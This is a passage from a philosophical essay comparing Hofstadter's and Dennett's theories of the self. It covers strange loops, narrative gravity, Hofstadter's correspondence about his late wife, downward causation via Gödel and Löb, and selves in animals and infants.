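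Hofstadter's debts to Dennett are easier to document. In 2007, Hofstadter named him among the more than forty authors who had most influenced his thinking about minds, brains and self-reference. His bibliography includes seven books by Dennett and the narrative-gravity essay, in addition to *The Mind's I*. He accepts most of the arguments in Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room* (1984), but can't agree that people have free will "of any sort", and he expects the two of them to argue it out one day. The science writer John Horgan visited Hofstadter in 2016 and reports in *The Cognitive Scientist* that Hofstadter thinks many theorists reject the strange loop because they dislike the idea that consciousness is an illusion, with Dennett as the exception.

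Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* goes further and calls half of the theory in *I Am a Strange Loop* essentially that of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. The reviewer finds the other half, about loops, quite convincing. If the half credited to Dennett is the claim that the "I" is a hallucination, the dates count against the attribution. Hofstadter came to see consciousness as a mirage in his teens, about 1961, and the book's prologue is a dialogue he wrote then to capture the idea. Dennett may have helped him develop it but wasn't its source. Likewise, a resemblance to Hofstadter in Dennett's work doesn't necessarily mean that Dennett took the idea from him.

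### Where the two accounts differ

If Dennett did start from the picture he shared with Hofstadter in 1981, he changed most of its parts.

| | Hofstadter | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| What the self is | A very large symbol, made of patterns of brain activity | The central character of a person's story |
| What closes the loop | The brain's symbols include one for the creature and its own symbols | People hear the questions they ask, and answer them |
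| Gödel | The model for self-reference in a system of meaningless parts | No role in the narrative-gravity essay |
| Language and culture | They enrich and stabilise a self-symbol that began with perception | They install most of the machinery of human consciousness |
| Other people | They show a person what she is like, and carry rough copies of her | They ask for her reasons, and help to interpret her |
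| Where the self is | Mainly in one brain, and partly in others | Roughly where the body is, but in no particular part of it |

Dennett's account also contains a loop. In his story of the ancestor who answered his own question, Dennett calls speaking and listening an inefficient "part of the loop", which people later shortened by talking silently. The ancestor might have been asking where he had left his axe. His words only had to carry the problem from one part of his brain to another, which they could do without representing him. By Hofstadter's standards, that is ordinary feedback. The self enters Dennett's account later, when people need somebody for all this talk to be about.

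This may also be why Dennett could do without Gödel. Hofstadter was struck that a system with no word for "I" could refer to itself. Dennett starts with a language that already has such words, so his novel-writing machine can print "Call me Gilbert" as its first sentence. The grammar of that sentence isn't mysterious, and Dennett wants to know what "me" refers to.

They also disagree about what sets human beings apart. Hofstadter points to an ability to form new categories without limit. In the passage about virtual machines, Dennett points to habits that people pick up from their culture, such as justifying and reproaching themselves and talking over plans before acting, and he denies that human thinking depends on any dedicated brain structure that other animals lack. A person who has learned to give reasons to others can consider those reasons, reject them, and act differently. On this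 account, a large part of what Hofstadter would call the self-symbol is a set of social skills.

Hofstadter and Dennett differ less than the table suggests on whether a self is a pattern in the brain or an interpreter's abstraction. Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, denies that the self is an illusion and calls it an abstraction, like dollars, poems and software, which are made of no material but depend on material vehicles. Poems and software are much more like Hofstadter's patterns than a centre of gravity is. Nenu notes that both men regard large everyday things, including living organisms, as complex patterns.

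Hofstadter is unclear about how the self relates to the brain. A reviewer for Times Higher Education complains that he variously describes the self as housed in, realised in, located in, or identical with the brain or its loops. The difference matters because a self that is identical with the activity of one brain ends when that brain dies, but if the brain only houses it, it could also exist elsewhere.

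### Carol Hofstadter

Hofstadter's wife, Carol, died suddenly of a brain tumour in 1993, aged forty-two, when their children were five and two. In late March 1994, while living in Italy with the children, Hofstadter began writing to Dennett about her. The exchange lasted until August and ran to about thirty-five pages, roughly nine-tenths of them by Hofstadter. He published about a quarter of it, edited and rearranged, in *I Am a Strange Loop*.

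He argued in these emails that some of Carol's consciousness survived in the brains of people who had known her well, above all in his own. He thought that years of closeness had given his brain more than memories of her. They had built a blurred, coarse-grained copy of her strange loop that sometimes let him see the world as she had. He compared this to learning a foreign language. At first learners translate from their native language, but eventually they think in the new one, perhaps with an accent. After nearly fifty years of marriage, each of his parents had become what he called a "fluent be-er" of the other.

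At their daughter Monica's third birthday party, Hofstadter tried to look at her "for Carol" and wondered what he could mean by it. He remembered an evening in 1983, before he and Carol were married, when they saw a small girl outside a restaurant and both longed for a daughter like her. It seemed to him that he could now feel joy on behalf of the man he had been then, and so perhaps also on behalf of Carol, who had wanted the same thing at the same moment. The obvious objection is that his life is a continuation of that man's, while Carol's ended. Hofstadter would say that this begs the question, because he thinks sameness of pattern is what connects him to his younger self too.

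In the chapter before the emails, Hofstadter illustrates the idea with two television cameras, each filming its own screen and close enough to pick up the other's. Each screen shows its own loop in fine detail and the other loop as a small, grainy patch. Even if the graininess were removed and each screen held a perfect copy of the other loop, the systems would still be distinct, because tilting a camera tilts the whole picture only on the screen it feeds. Similarly, a person's senses feed her own brain directly and reach other brains only through talk, pictures and the like. Hofstadter uses this to explain why each brain has one main self even if it contains several others.

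Hofstadter also compares people to computers that can run one another's programs. Any modern computer can imitate any other, though perhaps very slowly, and he thinks that human brains can copy almost any kind of pattern, including other people's points of view. Dennett uses the idea of a virtual machine to explain how a brain has one train of words, while Hofstadter uses it to explain how one brain could run more than one person.

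Hofstadter himself raises the difference between being a person and representing one. He asks Dennett whether his own model of Carol might be the wrong kind of structure to be an "I", because it points at her and not at itself. He guesses that in a sufficiently rich model the pointers would become fluid, and would refer to the Carol symbol in his brain as validly as to the one that had been in hers. He gives no independent reason for this guess, and his general account makes it hard to accept. Carol's self-symbol stood for the creature whose brain contained it, and what that creature did and felt updated it. The copy is in someone else's brain, and Carol no longer does or feels anything that could update it.

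*The Mind's I* had asked whether mentality is more like milk or like a song, and, as The New York Review of Books complained, readers could tell that the right answer was "song". A picture of milk contains no milk, but someone who hums a tune badly has still hummed that tune, or some of it. Hofstadter's claim about Carol follows from taking the comparison with a song seriously.

Hofstadter extended the claim beyond brains. He argued that if a large enough set of diaries and videotapes would contain a significant percentage of a person, then a single photograph must contain a tiny fraction of her. This doesn't follow, because some properties appear only above a threshold. Hofstadter says that a machine becomes able to imitate every other machine only once it passes a certain level of complexity. He also holds that consciousness is thinking, and a photograph doesn't think. A photograph of Carol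 could prompt thoughts in someone looking at it, but those thoughts would be in that person's brain.

The case of Jim, a friend's father who had Alzheimer's disease, raises a different difficulty. In a passage he read aloud to Horgan, reported in *The Cognitive Scientist*, Hofstadter says that before Jim's body dies his soul will be so dim that it might as well not exist, but that partial, low-resolution copies will survive in other people. He calls these copies a "soular corona", after the ring of light around an eclipsed sun. It seems to follow that there would then be more of Jim in his family than in Jim. That might be true of his jokes and opinions, but Jim could still feel cold or frightened, and the copies in other people's brains would not feel his cold or fear.

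Hofstadter foresaw that readers might dismiss all this as a grieving man's refusal to accept a death, and he admits that he sometimes wondered about that himself. He was relieved to find old notes, written before Carol showed any sign of illness, that described the merging of their souls in similar terms. The notes are good evidence that the doctrine didn't originate in his grief, though they have no bearing on whether it is true.

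Dennett's side of the correspondence is almost entirely missing from the book. Hofstadter says that Dennett mostly commented briefly on whether he agreed, and served as a calm sounding board. The one passage printed is about an old racing boat in Maine called *Desperate Lark*, which Dennett thought was perhaps the most beautiful sailboat he had ever seen. He wrote that Hofstadter too had set out on a desperate lark, that this was "just what you should be doing right now", and that Hofstadter would come back "restored to balance", with his friends waiting on the shore. Dennett neither accepts nor rejects the idea that Carol survived in Hofstadter. One could read some reserve into his implication that Hofstadter was off balance for the moment, but he was consoling a friend.

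Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity and to a fictional character, and the two comparisons have different implications for whether a self can outlast its body. When a chair burns, its centre of gravity ceases to exist too, but a fictional character can outlive everyone who knew the author. Hofstadter and Dennett also disagree about where a fictional character exists. Hofstadter wrote to Dennett that the Holden Caulfield symbol in J. D. Salinger's brain, while Salinger was writing *The Catcher in the Rye*, was all there ever was to Caulfield. In the narrative-gravity essay, Dennett had said that Sherlock Holmes is made out of the text and the culture around it, so he isn't tied to any single brain. On that view, Carol's story survives wherever people tell it, and she is still its central character, but she can't add to it or revise it. An observer also doesn't need to suppose that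 there were two selves in Hofstadter's chair to make sense of what he did at the pizzeria, because he knew what Carol had wanted and wanted it too.

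## Whether a self made of patterns or stories is real and can act

If a self is a pattern in the brain or a character in a story, it is hard to see how it could make someone pick up a telephone, since nerves and muscles seem able to move the hand without help from an "I". Hofstadter's answer appeals to downward causality, the supposed power of a high-level pattern or meaning to determine what happens among the parts that compose it. His thinking about the problem owes much to a 1965 essay by the split-brain researcher Roger Sperry, who asked which causal forces in the skull control which others.

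### The domino that never falls

Hofstadter's best example is an imaginary computer built from dominoes, which he calls the chainium. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again after it falls, so the chains can carry one signal after another. Someone lays out the chains to test whether a number is prime, and enters 641 by standing 641 dominoes in a row. One stretch of the network will fall only if the machine finds a number other than 1 and 641 that divides 641 exactly. When the machine runs, that stretch stays up.

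An onlooker points to a domino in the stretch and asks why it never falls. One could answer that the domino before it never falls, which is true but leaves open why that one never falls. A better answer is that 641 is prime. The search for a divisor can stop at 25, because 26 × 26 is more than 641. Dividing 641 by each prime up to 25 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23) leaves a remainder, so nothing ever sets the stretch falling.

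Hofstadter concedes that primality is not a physical force and that local physical laws determine how every domino behaves. But in a passage that Nenu quotes, he insists that the primality of 641 plays a causal role, because the "most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" of the domino machine depends on it.

Hofstadter is right that the primality of 641 explains why the stretch stays standing. The same explanation covers other primes, such as 643, and any other machine that tests numbers correctly, whatever its layout and materials, whereas a list of every fall would describe a single run. But it doesn't follow that primality is a cause. Suppose a tiler tries to lay 641 square tiles in a solid rectangle at least two tiles wide. He fails because 641 is prime, yet nobody would say that its primality did anything to the tiles. In the chainium, if a person changed the number of dominoes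 in the input row to 642, the stretch would fall, because 642 is even. It seems better to say that the size of the row is the cause, and that arithmetic explains why a row of that size has that effect. This still partly supports Hofstadter, since the size of a row is not a property of any one domino in it.

### Gödel's sentence as a cause

Hofstadter thinks Gödel's proof contains a purer case of "downward" causation, in which a formula's hidden meaning has causal power over whether the formula is derivable. Someone could derive formulas from the axioms forever without learning whether the Gödel sentence G has a proof, but anyone who knows that G is equivalent to its own unprovability can see that a consistent system won't prove it. In the preface to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter extends the idea to brains, where he says "a mere pattern called 'I' can shove around inanimate particles".

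Even in logic, the meaning of G doesn't by itself determine whether G can be proved. An inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, including its own Gödel sentence, even though that sentence is constructed the same way and has the same kind of meaning as any other Gödel sentence. Hofstadter says we know that *Principia Mathematica* is consistent. If he is right, its consistency and the meaning of G together rule out a proof of G.

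Nenu's main objection is that Hofstadter uses "cause" in two senses. Hofstadter wants to know how a self could affect events in a brain, but his example comes from arithmetic, where there are no events. The reason why the Gödel sentence G has no proof is not an event that stops a proof from appearing, so the example can't show how a self could affect anything. A defender might reply that the self is abstract too, since it is a pattern. Nenu answers that being abstract isn't enough, because selves, unlike mathematical objects, change.

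Hofstadter's reply is that he uses "cause" broadly, for whatever pattern makes an event intelligible. Nenu has some sympathy with this, since people at a comedy show who are asked what made them laugh will name the joke, not the contraction of muscles in their chests. But on this reading, Hofstadter claims only that we can't do without high-level explanations. Nenu describes him as ultimately a reductionist, for whom physical causation comes first and mental causation is a useful fairy tale. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim about shoving particles, but not against the more modest claim about explanation.

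Nenu then argues that the modest claim doesn't need Gödel. He treats chess as a formal system whose only axiom is the starting position and whose theorems are the positions that players can reach by legal moves. In one example, a white bishop stands on g5 although the pawns that shut it in at the start of the game have never moved. There are far too many possible games for anyone to find out by trial whether players could reach this position. But the bishop that starts on c1 can leave only after the pawn on b2 or d2 has moved. White's other bishop travels on squares of the other colour. And the bishop on g5 can't be a promoted pawn, because all eight white pawns are still on the board. So players can't reach the position, and we know this from facts about whole games rather than from any sequence of moves.

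This is as good an example of a high-level reason as Hofstadter's, even though a chess position has no meaning and doesn't refer to itself. So Gödel's proof adds something only if it shows that *meaning* determines what a system can prove.

### Sentences equivalent to their own provability

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the counterpart of G without the word "not". The diagonal lemma, which produced G, also yields a sentence H such that the system F proves

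H ↔ Prov(code of H)

H is equivalent to the claim that F proves H, but that equivalence alone doesn't show whether F proves it. Similarly, the sentence "This sentence is true" can consistently be either true or false, and its meaning doesn't determine which.

Martin Löb answered Henkin's question in 1955. Write Prov(A) as short for Prov(code of A). Löb's theorem states that if F proves "Prov(A) → A", where the arrow means "if ... then", then F proves A itself. The proof depends on three conditions, which the usual definition of provability meets:

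1. If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A).
2. F proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
3. F proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

Suppose F proves Prov(A) → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S for which F proves

S ↔ (Prov(S) → A)

We reason inside F and assume that S is provable. By the first two conditions, Prov(S) → A is then provable, and by the third, Prov(S) is provable. From these, the second condition gives that A is provable, and A follows by our supposition. F has therefore proved Prov(S) → A. Since S is equivalent to this statement, F proves S, and by the first condition it also proves Prov(S). From Prov(S) and Prov(S) → A, F derives A.

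The equivalence that defines H includes Prov(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem F proves H. Hofstadter would have predicted this result, but the meaning of H was not enough to establish it. Löb's proof needed three facts about how F handles provability.

Without those facts, the result can be the opposite. Nenu states Hofstadter's principle as a general thesis: if a sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has a certain status in a system, such as being provable or refutable, then it has that status. He cites results by Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo that refute this thesis. They found three definitions of provability for the system of arithmetic in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The corresponding Henkin sentences are provable on the first definition, undecidable on the second and refutable on the third.

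A construction in the style of one that Georg Kreisel gave in 1953 shows how a Henkin sentence can be refutable. It uses the property of having a proof and not being sentence number *t*. With Gödel's technique, we can choose *t* so that sentence number *t*, which we'll call T, attributes this property to itself. T is then equivalent to the claim that T has a proof and *t* is not *t*. F refutes T because it refutes the second part. If F is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove T, so excluding T removes no provable sentence. The property then belongs to exactly the sentences that have proofs, even though F refutes the sentence that attributes it to itself.

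Hofstadter could reply, as Nenu acknowledges, that he only meant definitions that meet Löb's conditions. Our odd property fails the second condition. To meet it, F would have to prove that T never follows from things F proves, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The reply seems fair, because a definition with a special exception for one sentence isn't what anybody means by provability, even if it picks out the right sentences.

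Nenu responds that nobody could tell whether a definition meets the conditions by looking at it written out in full. In that form, the Gödel sentence of Hofstadter's system fills a page, and only someone who knows how a logician built it can read it. We have no such knowledge of brains, and nobody has proposed counterparts of Löb's conditions for them. This shows that we couldn't recognise downward causality in a brain by analogy with logic, but brains may still have it. The reply to Nenu has another problem, which he doesn't pursue. Löb's conditions concern what F can derive, so Hofstadter can preserve the link between meaning and provability only by relying on facts about the lower level.

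Landsman's objection that Gödel's loop closes on the lowest level and the brain's on the highest also bears on causation. Ironically, he notes, scientific papers about neurons do connect the top level with a lower one, but they neither explain consciousness nor give rise to it. The brain's loop may still be real if he is right, since symbols can represent symbols. But his objection is a strong reason not to use Gödel to show that the self acts on neurons, because even a perfect analogy would only connect high-level patterns with each other.

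### The exclusion argument

All these objections concern the analogy with logic. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument about high-level causes that does not depend on that analogy, and set it out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), among other works. In Ruth's case, the argument is that her decision to phone Paul depends on the firing of her neurons but is not the same thing as that firing. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and for the movement of her thumb that cause is the firing. The decision could then be a cause only if the movement had two complete causes, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. It would be absurd to suppose that every human action is like that, so the decision caused nothing.

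One way out is to say that the decision and the firing are the same thing. The heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules, so the two don't compete as causes when a heated balloon bursts. Hofstadter's comparison between thinking and thermodynamics suggests this answer, and Kim thought that mental states could keep their causal powers only if such a reduction succeeded. But a functionalist expects the same decision to consist of different activity in different brains, or of something other than neurons in a machine. Deciding would then not be identical with any one kind of firing, and a defender of this answer would still have to explain why it matters that the firing amounted to a decision.

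Interventionists reply by disputing Kim's notion of a cause. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the American philosopher James Woodward argues that one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second, provided the change does not affect the second by some other route. If a friend had told Ruth that Paul was asleep, she would have changed her mind and not phoned. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently but still amounted to the same decision, she would still have phoned. So her decision made a difference to whether she phoned, but the exact pattern of firing did not.

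Stephen Yablo, another American philosopher, has a simpler example. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. So the triangle's being red is a better answer to what caused the peck than its being scarlet.

Critics such as Michael Baumgartner have objected that nobody can change a decision without changing neurons, so a test that seems to show the effects of the decision may only show the effects of the neurons. To separate them, we would have to change the decision while holding every neuron fixed. Woodward replied that this demand is unreasonable when one thing depends on another in this way. He seems right, because by the same standard the temperature of an oven could never cook anything. Nobody can change the temperature while keeping the motion of every molecule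 the same.

The remaining disagreement is about what causation is. If causing means producing an effect in a way that leaves no role for any other cause, Kim's argument remains strong. But it may also imply that hearts and hurricanes cause nothing, although Kim denied that it does. If causing means making a difference, a high-level pattern can be a cause without adding any force to those of physics. This second sense suits Hofstadter's purposes better, although it supports a weaker claim than that patterns push particles around.

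It also makes his claim about the self testable. To find out whether Ruth's self-symbol played any part in the call, we would need to change only how she represents herself. If she would still phone after coming to think of herself as someone who forgets promises, her fondness for Paul may have been enough, and her self-symbol may have made no difference on this occasion.

### Patterns without Gödel

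In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended the reality of high-level things without using self-reference. He asked whether beliefs are real if nobody can find them as separate objects in the brain. He thanked Hofstadter, among others, for discussions that shaped the paper.

Dennett begins with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all of them in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, which produces five black bars. The program also added random errors, in proportions that varied between pictures. The bars are almost perfect in one picture, blurred in others, and invisible in the last.

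Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A sender can instead describe the bars, which takes few bits, and then list the exceptions. An efficient code for the exceptions needs about 75 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, about 420 if one in ten is wrong, and about 730 if one in four is wrong. If half the dots are wrong, it needs all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin the idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. He concludes that a pattern is real if *some* description of the data is more efficient than listing every dot, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The picture with half its dots wrong has no such pattern, even though the same program produced it.

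This puts Dennett between two positions. He holds that the pattern is not just a matter of opinion, because some descriptions save bits and others don't, but also that it is not a further object behind the dots.

He then turns to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which takes place on a grid of square cells. Each cell is either on or off, and the whole grid updates at every tick of a clock. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. These are the only rules, and no cell ever moves.

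Yet anyone who watches a glider, a group of five cells, sees it travel diagonally across the grid. After four ticks the same shape reappears one square further along. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. A person who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without calculating every cell, though the prediction may be wrong if stray debris breaks up a glider.

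People have shown that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such shapes. Dennett quotes the science writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, on a screen roughly three kilometres across. The computer could run a chess program. Someone who understood only Conway's rule would have to work out trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks to discover what came next, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could look for White's best move and would probably be right. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. We do the same with people. Anybody can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, though nobody could predict it by following the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

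In his essay on the self, Dennett called centres of gravity a theorist's fiction. In *Real Patterns* he compares them with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. The two are equally abstract and well defined, but he is willing to call centres of gravity real because they help people understand things, while the lost sock center does not. By this standard a self could be both an abstraction and real.

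In a footnote, Dennett answers some readers of a draft who had supposed that beliefs, as he describes them, have no effects. He says that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will understand it. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the size of the crowd much less than changing what they mean.

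Dennett's general claim needs a further test, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In his example, someone can change the wording of the sign and count the customers to see whether the wording makes a difference, whereas moving a barometer's needle will not bring rain. Dennett himself mentions such tests, and including them brings his position close to the interventionist one.

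*Real Patterns* supports more of Hofstadter's view than Gödel's proof does. It explains how Ruth's loyalty to her friends could be a fact about her without being an extra ingredient in her brain. It also shows why astrology is different, since, as Dennett observes, people have grown rich by selling its patterns but never by betting on them. One reason for caution is that "Ruth keeps her promises" does not strictly compress a description of her neurons, because nobody could recover their firing from it. Dennett allows for this by accepting inexact copies that keep only the pattern that matters to us. This gives a second reason for caution, because what counts as a good description then depends partly on our interests.

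Dennett welcomes the other difficulty. Two observers, Brown and Jones, might interpret a woman called Ella in different ways and predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, each treating the other's successes as noise. They might even disagree about whether she would take her own life. Dennett holds that the patterns they see could both be real, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of what she believed. If he is right about beliefs, the same is presumably true of selves. Someone who wants to know who Ella really was may find this consequence of the view hard to accept, but it doesn't refute the view.

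The paper defends beliefs and desires, and an interpreter might use those to predict what Ruth will do without supposing that she has a self as well. To apply the paper to the self, we also need some reason to think that supposing a single self behind her beliefs and desires improves the predictions.

### Living up to a story

The American philosopher J. David Velleman suggests how the story of a self could affect what a person does. The patient with the chicken and the shovel acted first and made up an explanation afterwards, but Velleman points out that the order can be reversed. *Living as Storytelling* (2006), a short essay that draws on his work, says that people decide what comes next in their story and then act so that their lives match it.

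When Ruth tells herself, "I'm going to phone Paul," she is partly predicting what she will do. Saying it also gives her a reason to phone him, because she likes her behaviour to make sense to her.

Velleman (2009), in *The Self as Narrator*, admits that a self that creates itself sounds paradoxical, like a rabbit that pulls itself out of a hat without a magician. The paradox disappears if we distinguish the storyteller from the story. Ruth's brain exists before the story does, and it both produces the story and moves her thumb. Dennett's robot could work the same way. If its program also steered its wheels to match whatever it had just written about Gilbert, the story would guide what the robot did as well as report it.

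Velleman (2020) argues in *Self to Self* that a man who thinks of himself as shy, or as interested in jazz, may become so partly because he thinks he is. Velleman adds that such a self-image is not what makes someone the same person over time. A man in an identity crisis may say he no longer knows who he is, but neither he nor anyone else doubts that he is the same man. This is one of Velleman's reasons for denying that "the self" names any single thing.

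His argument about action is sound but limited. People do make plans and carry them out because they have made them, and a plan is part of the story a person tells about their own future. Not everything people do fits this description, and *Living as Storytelling* treats cases in which people act first and adjust the story afterwards as failures of agency. But the argument shows only that telling the story has effects, not that the character in it does. Sebo illustrates the difference with someone who believes he is a great artist and therefore spends years working at his art. He may eventually become one, but the work was done by a person who believed he was a great artist, because at the start there was no great artist to do it.

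### When the story is wrong

Sebo's main objection to Dennett is that a self defined by a person's story can't explain what the person does when the story is mistaken. Suppose a man has forgotten every unkindness he did to his brother and sincerely thinks of himself as a loving sibling, then punches his brother in the face. If his self is the main character of his story, his self is a loving sibling, which doesn't help explain the punch. Requiring the storyteller to aim at the truth doesn't solve the problem, because this man does aim at it, and requiring him to succeed would leave very few people with selves.

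A physical centre of gravity doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A man can't raise his own by sincerely believing that his head weighs a hundred pounds. Sebo's centre of psychological gravity avoids the problem in the same way, because a person's story is only an attempt to describe it. Suppose a woman gives the existence of God a probability of 0.6 among religious friends and 0.4 among atheists, and spends half her time with each. The probability at her centre is 0.5. If she values work slightly more at the office and family slightly more at home, the two have equal value at her centre, and Sebo thinks that is a good guide to whether she should take a promotion.

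This is a clear improvement on Dennett's account. It also gives a reason to posit a self as well as beliefs and desires, because a stable summary is easier to use than a record of every fluctuation. When a person's states differ too much for one summary to be useful, as in dissociative identity disorder, Sebo allows each personality its own centre, just as an object with loosely connected parts has a centre of gravity for each part.

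Sebo's comparison with physics is still limited, because no theorem about dispositions matches the one that makes a centre of gravity useful. Near the ground, the weights of all the parts of a chair tend to tip it exactly as much as their total weight would if it acted at the centre of gravity. A man who is gentle at home and brutal at work has a centre of middling harshness, which predicts his behaviour in neither place. The woman in Sebo's example may never hold the belief at 0.5. Sebo accepts that such explanations are only approximately right, and he leaves open whether centres cause anything or only figure in explanations that resemble causal ones. On the interventionist view, we can be more definite, because changing the dispositions would change what the woman does, and the centre is a summary of them.

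### Whether stories can create selves

In *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, Avram Hiller questions whether a story could create a self. He accepts for the sake of argument that human beings lack the unity and continuity a real self would need. As he understands Dennett, we can still speak truly of selves because people tell stories that cohere around a single character. Hiller replies that characters also lack this unity and continuity.

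He imagines a novel that follows a woman called Eve from a farm to the city and then abroad. Halfway through, readers discover that "Eve" was the name of two different women, so using one name doesn't guarantee one character. In a longer conference paper, *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves*, he adds that the author's intentions normally settle whether a name refers to one character, but that Dennett's author is not a self. Dennett says that his novel-writing machine doesn't know it is creating a character, so it is hard to see how it could intend all its sentences to be about the same one.

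Hiller also turns the example of Sherlock Holmes's nostrils against Dennett. Readers assume that Holmes has two because people normally do. By the same reasoning, they should assume that a character in a life story is as disunified as people normally are. Dennett could stipulate that only characters with a sufficiently unified psychology are selves, but then he might as well apply that test directly to human beings, without using stories.

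The argument about intention is the weaker of the two. Gilbert's story is about one character because one robot's camera and movements keep supplying the events in it, whether or not the program intends anything. Hiller accepts that a life story can likewise keep referring to the same human being, much as a text can keep referring to the sun. But he objects that one human being may not be one character, as in *The Three Faces of Eve*. Dennett would probably agree and count more than one centre of narrative gravity.

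The argument from Holmes's nostrils succeeds against the view that storytelling gives human beings a strict unity they otherwise lack. It is weaker against the comparison with a centre of gravity, because even a loose heap of stones has one. Dennett can say that a life story needs to cohere only well enough for people to organise their expectations around its main character. But this reply also makes the self depend less on the story and more on what the human being is like, as in Sebo's account.

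Richard Menary makes the same point using the example of being hit by a cricket ball. He contrasts accounts that treat the narrative self as an abstraction, such as Dennett's, with his own, on which it depends on a living body. When a fast ball hits him on the forearm and he later tells people how much it hurt, he is describing something that happened to him, not to a collection of stories. Hiller thinks Menary overstates this, since a philosopher might treat fictional characters as abstract things to which a story can ascribe pain. Even so, ascribing pain to a character doesn't bruise anyone's arm, and a character can't dial a number. Ruth, the human being, makes the call, though how she represents herself and what she tells herself she is about to do can affect whether she makes it.

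## Whether a self needs concepts and stories: infants, animals, amnesia and machines

Ruth has a rich concept of herself and can tell stories about what she will do next, but a newborn baby has no such concept and can't tell stories. Hofstadter thinks a self is only as large as a creature's concept of itself, so a dog has a small one and a newborn hardly any. Dennett thinks an adult human's self depends on language and culture, but he allows that even a lobster has a simpler kind of self.

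### Souls of different sizes

Hofstadter often calls the self a "soul", without any religious meaning, and holds that souls come in different sizes. In *I Am a Strange Loop* he half-jokingly proposes a unit for them, the huneker, named after the music critic James Huneker, who warned "small-souled men" not to attempt a certain Chopin étude. A typical adult has about 100 hunekers and a mosquito perhaps one ten-billionth of a huneker. Scientific American put Gandhi at up to 200. In Hofstadter's view, a fertilised egg has essentially no soul, and a child's soul grows over many years.

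Hofstadter illustrates the differences with his video camera. He compares the simplest animals to a camera bolted to the top of the television, facing away, which can never film its own screen. Pets and young children are more like a camera on a short leash, which can turn far enough to film part of the screen. A dog has a respectable stock of concepts. Guide dogs learn a hundred words or more, and a dog often knows when its owner is displeased with it. But a dog can't keep forming new concepts without limit, so Hofstadter thinks it has only a rudimentary memory for particular events and no store of imagined futures.

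The scale matters to Hofstadter because it bears on what he may kill. At fifteen, he fainted when a graduate student in a Stanford laboratory asked him to fetch two guinea pigs for an experiment. At twenty-one, he gave up meat after reading "Pig", a Roald Dahl story in which a slaughterhouse kills a visitor along with the pigs. He went back to meat and gave it up again several times, and by his late thirties had settled on eating chicken and fish but no mammals. His principle was that people could sacrifice small enough souls for the desires of larger ones. While writing his chapter on souls, he suddenly felt uncomfortable about eating chicken and fish too, and stopped.

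That last change is hard to derive from the scale, because Hofstadter reports a new feeling about eating chickens but no new evidence about what they can represent. His view of children raises a similar problem. He says that a twenty-year-old has much more of a soul than a two-year-old, but denies that he would sooner sacrifice the child. His reasons are that the child could still develop a large soul and that evolution has made him respond to the child's cuteness. But a five-month-old fetus has the same potential, and he values its life less than its mother's. Cuteness explains why people protect small children, but it doesn't show that they should.

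Physics World complained that Hofstadter often gives no arguments for his analogies, and the scale is a fair example. It assigns each creature one number, although his theory offers several things to measure, including how many concepts a creature has, how far back its memory reaches and how well it knows itself. If these can vary independently, a single number cannot represent them all.

### Why a lobster doesn't eat itself

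Dennett starts with a much simpler kind of self. In *Consciousness Explained* he asks why a hungry lobster, which will eat other lobsters, doesn't eat itself. To avoid this, the lobster needs no concept of itself, only a nervous system that treats its own claws differently from other food within reach. Dennett uses the term "biological self" for this minimal tendency to distinguish oneself from the rest of the world in order to protect oneself.

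The boundary of a biological self can shift. People swallow their own saliva all day, but few would drink it from a glass after spitting it out. The boundary can also include things beyond the skin, such as a hermit crab's borrowed shell. Dennett regards even this simple self as an abstraction, a principle by which the organism works rather than one of its organs. Human beings also have a narrative self. Dennett thinks people protect and define themselves by telling stories, mostly without planning to, much as a spider spins its web without knowing why.

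Dennett doubts that other animals have much unity beyond the biological self. In *Animal Consciousness* (1995), he describes how a snake strikes at a mouse by sight, follows the dying mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch to swallow it. Even if the mouse dies in plain view, the snake still follows the scent trail to find it. Nothing in the snake seems to combine the senses into a single view of the mouse. Dogs are presumably better integrated, but he argues more generally that people shouldn't assume an animal has the kind of unity that language helps give humans.

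Newborn babies seem to have a biological self. When something touches their cheek, they tend to turn towards it with an open mouth. Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported in 1997 that babies less than a day old did this almost three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched the cheek as when their own hand did. Hofstadter could accept this result, since a baby can tell its own touch from someone else's without having a concept of itself. The result doesn't show when such a concept appears.

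### Mirrors

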